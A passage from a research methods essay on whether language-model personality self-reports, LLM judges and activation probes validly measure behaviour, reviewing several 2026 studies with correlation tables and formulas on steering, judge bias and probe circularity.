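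Both halves came from the same 25 models, so this replication shows that those models answered consistently, but other models might not produce the same factors. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the similarity for verbosity fell to 0.611. Confirmatory factor models of all 100 items also fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.646 at best. Using only 30 items raised the CFI to 0.813, still below the usual thresholds.

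To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday prompts five times, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged every reply except those from its own company's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last column is the reliability of the average human rating for each model.

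| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

Human raters and language-model judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were a poor guide to that behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as nearly two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, yet people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Contreras wrote the items for language models, so the mismatch can't be explained by questions that only suit humans, such as those about parties and friends.

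Noisy human ratings explain only part of the gap. If the self-report has reliability *r_xx* and the human rating has reliability *r_yy*, the highest correlation they could be expected to show is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}.$$

The maximum correlation for guardedness is about 0.78, far above the observed −0.14. For verbosity the maximum is about 0.56, so the observed 0.40 is 71% of it. Models seem to describe their verbosity fairly well, perhaps because preambles and disclaimers are easy to notice, but self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12).

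On responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judges' scores and 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who validated the questionnaire against judges alone would see only the higher correlation and probably accept the questionnaire. The correlation with judges remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The models and the judges may have learned in training to associate similar language with a helpful assistant.

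That explanation is tentative. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042 and would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. With 25 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significantly different from zero, and models from the same developer are not fully independent. Contreras estimates that confirming the verbosity result would take about 50 models.

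The set of replies was also narrow. On the four prompts meant to bring out caution, self-reported guardedness correlated at 0.35 with human ratings, though each model had only six to nine ratings on those prompts on average. The self-reports were also inconsistent, since the scenario items ranked the models almost independently of the agreement items on the same behaviours.

An earlier version of the study did not reverse-score some items. Correcting this removed a positive result for guardedness and weakened the finding about responsiveness, but the overall gap between self-report and behaviour remained.

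### When steering shifts the judge's scale

A judge is invariant under steering if the same conduct gets the same distribution of scores with and without it. In a simple model, the judge's score is

$$J = \tau + \lambda\theta + \beta f + \varepsilon,$$

where θ is the conduct of interest, *f* is a surface feature such as length, and β is the judge's response to that feature. Steering then changes the average score by

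$$\Delta J = \lambda\,\Delta\theta + \beta\,\Delta f.$$

Steering that makes replies longer or warmer can raise the score through the second term even if conduct doesn't change. The size of β differs between raters. Across Contreras's 25 models, verbosity ratings from language-model judges had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

Whether length or tone should affect a score depends on the trait. Length is part of verbosity, and tone is part of warmth. But if a developer wants an agreeable assistant that compromises in disputes, friendlier phrasing should not raise the agreeableness score of a model that still refuses every compromise.

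In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that most of the persona effect in two models came from three attention heads, components that move information between tokens. These heads mainly affected style and had little effect on facts or instruction-following. Steering only these heads still raised judges' scores for traits such as evil and sycophancy, so some of the rise may reflect a style that the judge associates with the trait.

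The same study also shows why researchers need judges. Under strong steering, the judge detected a collapse in coherence that a standard knowledge test missed. Accuracy on that test changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas.

A valid judge's scores must also change when the conduct changes, because a judge that gave every text the same score would also be unaffected by wording. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both requirements with small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made a claim go further beyond its evidence, and human annotators classified them. The researchers set seven judges' thresholds so that wording edits would rarely change a verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered.

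Judges of personality may do better or worse than judges of scientific claims, but the same method can easily be used to test them. A researcher could take a reply from the trust game and rewrite the explanation in a colder tone while leaving the payment at $30. A judge that scores forgiving conduct should give the same score as before. The researcher could then restore the warm explanation and change the payment to $3, and the score should fall.

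### What agreement can establish

When several judges agree, their scores probably don't depend on one model's quirks. Agreement can't rule out a bias that all the judges share. Suppose that 40% of the variance in each judge's scores comes from the conduct, 40% from a shared liking for trait words, and 20% from errors specific to that judge. Any two judges would then correlate at 0.80. Averaging many of them would remove the individual errors, but the average would still correlate with the conduct at only

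$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.4}} = 0.71.$$

In a steering study, the judges' shared bias may differ between conditions. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this in a system of cooperating agents. A judge checked for statements that contradicted the facts, so it also penalised agents for reporting a team-mate's false claim. Three capable judges made the same mistake when the researchers scored them in the same way. The mistake was more common in one experimental condition than the other, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise. An agreeableness rubric that rewards apologies could also bias a comparison if steering makes the model apologise more.

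A judge and human raters can also agree because they share a source of error. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of answers, such as their length. Across five public datasets for testing judges, these predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in one widely used set. A judge can therefore match many human preferences without assessing the quality the researcher cares about.

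### Blind ratings with and without steering

Before comparing a judge with people, a steering team should check that the judge scores consistently when its instructions are reworded, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends. The team can then collect steered and unsteered replies to the same questions, shuffle them, remove any persona prompt or label, and have both people and the judge rate every reply on the same scale.

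Correlations alone won't show whether steering shifted the judge. The useful quantity is the change in the gap between the judge's average score and the human average:

$$D = (\bar J_{\text{steered}} - \bar H_{\text{steered}}) - (\bar J_{\text{unsteered}} - \bar H_{\text{unsteered}}).$$

If the judge's ratings rise by 1.2 points and human ratings rise by 0.5, *D* is 0.7. The judge may be exaggerating the effect of steering, even if the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.9. If *D* is near zero, the judge and the human raters agree about the size of the change.

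This test needs more replies than a correlation does. The formula for the smallest detectable change also applies to *D* if the standard error of measurement is replaced by the standard deviation of the gap between judge and human ratings. If that standard deviation is 0.5, the smallest detectable *D* is 0.14 points with 100 replies per condition. Feng and colleagues had five replies for each direction at each strength, which would raise it to 0.62, so their comparison with human raters could have missed a half-point shift in the judge's scoring of one trait.

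Blinding is imperfect because raters can easily recognise some strongly steered text. People also respond to tone, so they might share the judge's bias, and *D* would then stay at zero. To limit this, one group of raters could score their general impression while another records only what the model did, such as how much money it offered or whether it corrected a user's mistake. If the impression changes and the recorded conduct doesn't, that is evidence of a change in style.

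## Self-ratings compared with a model's internal activations

Judges and human raters see only the text a model writes. With an open-weight model, researchers can also read the activations behind the text and check whether the model's self-ratings agree with them. Agreement would be good evidence of validity by Campbell and Fiske's standard, because asking a question and reading activations are very different methods.

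Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, made this comparison for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They asked about momentary states, such as how happy the model was "right now", whereas a personality trait is a tendency across many situations. An extraverted person can be quiet for an evening, so an extraversion item could be valid even if its answers did not follow the activations from one turn to the next. The results therefore apply to personality questionnaires only by analogy.

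### Building and checking a probe

A probe is a simple formula, fitted to labelled examples, that estimates some property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = h \cdot v,$$

where *h* is the activation, *v* the list of weights and *s* the probe score.

To make the wellbeing probe, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, under two system prompts, an instruction to be happy and an instruction to be sad. The probe's weights are the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, with each number divided by its variance so that a few very large ones don't outweigh the rest. This is close to how steering directions are made, and the team used the same vectors for steering.

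The probes were also checked in two ways that didn't involve self-ratings. In the first, the model was steered up and down along each probe's direction, and a judge model from another developer chose which of the two replies sounded happier, more interested and so on. It chose correctly 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. In the second, the model was told mid-conversation to respond "in the happiest way possible" or in the saddest, that instruction was deleted, and the probe was read on the new reply. The score was higher for the happy reply. The equivalent difference appeared in all 32 combinations of model and state and was significant in 31.

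These checks show that the probes detect how the text sounds. They may detect nothing more, since the prompt for sadness is largely about tone and even rules out exclamation marks. Martorell and Bianchi accept this limitation but reply that a self-rating is a poor measure if it doesn't match even the mood of the model's last reply.

### What asking does to the reading

Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty were about everyday topics, and the other forty were about topics, such as another rejected job application, that were meant to bring out a particular state. After each reply, the team asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. They left the question and answer out of the conversation so that neither could affect later turns. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

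The table shows how much of the variance in ratings the matching probe explained. The middle column covers only the model-state pairs with a significant positive association, which inflates the figures. The last column covers all 32 pairs.

| Where the team read the probe | Selected pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Over the reply before the question | 2.0% (13 pairs) | 1.0% |
| At the start of the answer to the question | 13.6% (19 pairs) | 8.4% |
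| At the start of the next ordinary reply | 1.5% (4 pairs) | 0.5% |

The rating was much more strongly associated with activations after the question than with those before it. Part of this difference may be trivial, because the team read the later score at the token where the model computes its rating, so the probe may partly pick up the rating itself. A mismatch in time doesn't explain the weak association with the earlier activations, since it rose only slightly when the team asked how the model had felt while writing its last response.

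Asking about a feeling also shifted the probe score, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last response shifted the score by the same amount, and for each state the average shift had the same direction whatever the question was about. The shift therefore more likely comes from the answer format than from a change in the feeling, since the model is about to write one digit instead of a paragraph.

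If a rating question shifted every conversation's probe score by the same amount, the shift would cancel out of a before-and-after comparison, as a constant effect of wording would. A more serious problem is that the question also changes how the conversations rank. Probe scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation was only 0.12 when a rating question replaced the user's next message. Conversations that had been unusually cheerful therefore mostly did not have unusually high scores after the question.

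Average self-ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose across the ten turns, while the probe scores for all three fell. A team that used self-ratings to check a persona during a long conversation could report that it was growing happier while its replies sounded less happy.

### Sensitive to steering, but not specific

Martorell and Bianchi then steered each model along a probe's direction while asking it about the same state. The rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs and moved significantly in the wrong direction in two. Averaged over the models, ratings under upward and downward steering differed by 2.1 points for wellbeing and about one point for the other states.

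In a random-direction control on the two smallest Llama models, the probe's direction moved the rating more than any of the 20 random directions in four of eight cases. In Llama 1B, steering along the interest direction changed the interest rating by 0.70 points, while one random direction changed it by 3.83. The steering results are therefore good evidence in some cases and weak evidence in others.

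Where the effect is real, it shows causal sensitivity, meaning that the rating depends on something along the steered direction. Discriminant validity requires more, namely that the rating depends on its own state more than on other states. A simple model shows the difference:

$$r = b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + \varepsilon.$$

Here *r* is the happiness rating, *s*₁ the wellbeing score and *s*₂ the interest score. Steering that raises only *s*₁ will raise the rating whenever *b*₁ is positive, however large *b*₂ is. If *b*₁ is 0.2 and *b*₂ is 0.6, steering wellbeing raises the rating, but most ordinary differences in happiness ratings come from interest.

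In Llama 8B, steering along the wellbeing direction changed the model's wellbeing rating by 3.35 points, one of the largest effects in the study. Yet in unsteered conversations, that rating rose by only 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the wellbeing probe, but by 0.77 for each standard deviation of the interest probe. Across all the models, a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 pairs, compared with the 8 expected if probes were assigned at random.

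Ratings of different states had an average correlation of 0.23, while the probe scores for those states correlated at −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. The models' ratings of themselves also correlated with their ratings of the user, at 0.27 to 0.38, almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant". Much of a rating may therefore come from the general mood of the conversation. Larger models distinguished somewhat better between themselves and the user in their ratings, but their ratings were no more specific to the matching probe.

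Steering can also change a rating without the model being able to name what has changed. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected directions for pain, sadness and fear into models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and compared reports of the model's state with reports based only on the text. In 106 of 108 combinations of conditions, the state report was never correct when the text-based report was wrong. Reports also depend on the wording around the question. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad kept the change to the activations fixed and varied the example answers in the prompt. Misleading examples shifted the reports towards the kind of answer they showed. This is a failure of invariance, since the same intervention produced different reports in different prompts.

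### Steering before or during the question

In Llama 3B, Martorell and Bianchi also varied when the steering was active. The table shows the change in rating between downward and upward steering.

| State | Throughout | Only before the question | Only from the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

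Steering before the question shifted the probe score for the preceding reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations. The model could still use those altered activations when it answered, but of its self-ratings, only focus changed noticeably.

Researchers who steer a model's personality usually leave the steering on while the model fills in the questionnaire. The steering may therefore raise the extraversion score mostly by changing the answers directly, in which case the higher score would be poor evidence that the model was more extraverted earlier in the conversation.

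### Steering every trait and asking about every trait

Martorell and Bianchi steered only along the direction for the state they were asking about. A fuller test is a steering-response matrix, in which researchers steer along every direction in turn and record the change in every score. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) built such a matrix in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* and compared it with correlations between human traits.

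Their human data came from 272 Taiwanese university students who completed seven questionnaires, with 16 subscales in total, measuring qualities such as extraversion, loneliness and life satisfaction. The team recorded Llama 8B's activations for prompts containing the students' answers, then fitted a regression from the activations to each subscale score. They used the regression weights as steering directions, added each one at seven strengths, and measured how the model's expected answers changed on all 16 subscales.

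The matrix will resemble the human correlations if steering towards loneliness lowers life satisfaction and the other pairs also follow the human pattern. In this run, the matrix and the human correlations correlated at .28 (p = .009). A separate run with nine contrastive directions gave .14 (p = .216), but it compared 36 pairs of subscales instead of 120, so the two results could easily reflect the same underlying value.

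How the directions were made may matter more than the number of pairs. Lonely students tend to be less satisfied with their lives, so regressions on their real scores will tend to give loneliness and satisfaction opposing directions even before steering. This builds in some resemblance to the human pattern. For the contrastive directions, the team set one subscale's answers to the maximum or minimum and filled in the others at random, so the students' correlations did not influence the directions. The contrastive run was therefore the cleaner test, but its result was unclear.

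Social desirability could also produce a resemblance. Before comparing the matrices, the team removed each direction's average effect on all subscales and each subscale's average response to all directions. This removes a general push towards high answers, but flattery has a different form. If direction *i* makes answers more flattering by *f_i*, and subscale *j* has desirability *d_j*, the change is *f_i d_j*. After the averages are gone, what remains is

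$$(f_i - \bar f)(d_j - \bar d).$$

Desirable subscales would still rise together and undesirable ones would still fall, much as they do in human data.

Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory and say it does not show that these directions produce the model's ordinary answers. Other instruction-tuned models also gave positive results, but another run on Llama 8B gave weaker ones. The current version is more cautious than the abstract on the conference's page, which concluded that models encode structured representations aligned with psychological constructs.

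The study also shows that probes can read trait information from a model's activations even when its contrastive directions are not well organised. In Qwen 14B, probes recovered the students' pattern of trait correlations about equally well in the base model (a match of 0.82) and the instruction-tuned model (0.84). But the similarities between contrastive directions matched the human pattern at only 0.13 in the base model, compared with 0.66 after tuning.

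### Scoring personality from activations

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose to replace self-ratings with a score taken partly from activations. In their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), the model answers the same questions under three prompts. One elicits the trait, one suppresses it and one is neutral. A model judge scores the elicited and suppressed answers from 0 to 100, which gives a high anchor and a low anchor. The activations then determine where the neutral answers fall between them:

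$$c = \frac{(n-a)\cdot(b-a)}{\lVert b-a\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{score} = S_a + c\,(S_b - S_a).$$

Here *a*, *b* and *n* are the average activations under the suppressing, eliciting and neutral prompts, and *S_a* and *S_b* are the two anchors. The method limits *c* to values between 0 and 1. For extraversion in Qwen 2.5 7B, the anchors were 15.0 and 75.5 and *c* was about 0.46, which gives a score of 42.9.

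Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with ten sets of prompts. For Qwen's extraversion, the standard deviation was 2.5 points with PVNI, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 on two questionnaires and 15.3 when the judge scored open-ended answers directly. PVNI varied least for every trait and model they tested.

Low variation across wordings doesn't show that the score describes the neutral model. The table uses the team's results for Qwen with English prompts and adds the midpoint between the anchors.

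| Trait | Low anchor | High anchor | Midpoint | PVNI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.5 | 98.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 74.0 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| Extraversion | 15.0 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 42.9 |
| Agreeableness | 80.5 | 98.5 | 89.5 | 93.4 |
| Neuroticism | 14.0 | 64.5 | 39.3 | 36.6 |

Someone who ignored the neutral activations and took the midpoint would get within four points of PVNI on every trait. Geometry offers an explanation, because the formula for *c* is equivalent to

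$$c = \frac12 + \frac{\lVert n-a\rVert^2 - \lVert n-b\rVert^2}{2\lVert b-a\rVert^2}.$$

When the neutral activations are equally far from both prompted conditions, *c* is one half. This can happen because the neutral model has a moderate level of the trait, or because it isn't playing a character and so differs from both prompted conditions. In an earlier preprint, Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the neutral activations may lie off the line between the two prompted conditions, and that directions for different traits can be correlated. The published version leaves out both limitations.

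The team's evidence of convergent validity has the same weakness. For each model, they correlated PVNI scores with questionnaire scores across the five traits. Qwen's correlations with the two questionnaires were 0.85 and 0.86. The midpoints in the table correlate at 0.86 with both questionnaires. With only five points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so none of these is.

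Some PVNI scores also differed from the judge's. The judge gave Llama 8B's open-ended answers an average neuroticism score of 12.1, while the PVNI score was 32.1. Ma and colleagues describe personality as a behavioural bias under a particular task and scoring method, and say PVNI is not evidence of human-like personality.

### When one direction steers and measures

Ma and colleagues did not test PVNI on steered models, but it might appeal to a steering team looking for a stable score. The danger is circularity. Suppose the team steers by adding α(*b* − *a*) to the activations at the layer where PVNI reads them, and keeps the original anchors. The neutral average moves to *n* + α(*b* − *a*), so, until it reaches the limit of 1,

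$$c_{\text{after}} = c_{\text{before}} + \alpha.$$

With the extraversion anchors above and α = 0.3, the team's addition to the activations raises the score by 18 points even if the model writes exactly the same words.

The team can also make the opposite mistake by repeating the whole procedure on the steered model. All three averages then shift by the same vector, which cancels out, so *c* stays the same unless the model's text or its later processing also changes. The same intervention can therefore add α or nothing to *c*, depending on whether the team recalculates the reference points.

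Reading a later layer does not fully solve this, because each layer adds its output to the existing activations, so much of the steering vector carries forward. A probe built from different examples helps only if its direction doesn't overlap with the steering direction, but two directions for the same trait usually overlap.

A cleaner method is to have the steered model write its replies, then run that text through the unsteered model and read the probe from the unsteered model's activations. The score can then change only if the text has changed. Martorell and Bianchi did something similar when they deleted the instruction to sound happy before reading the probe. A probe used this way works much like a model judge, and researchers should test it the same way.
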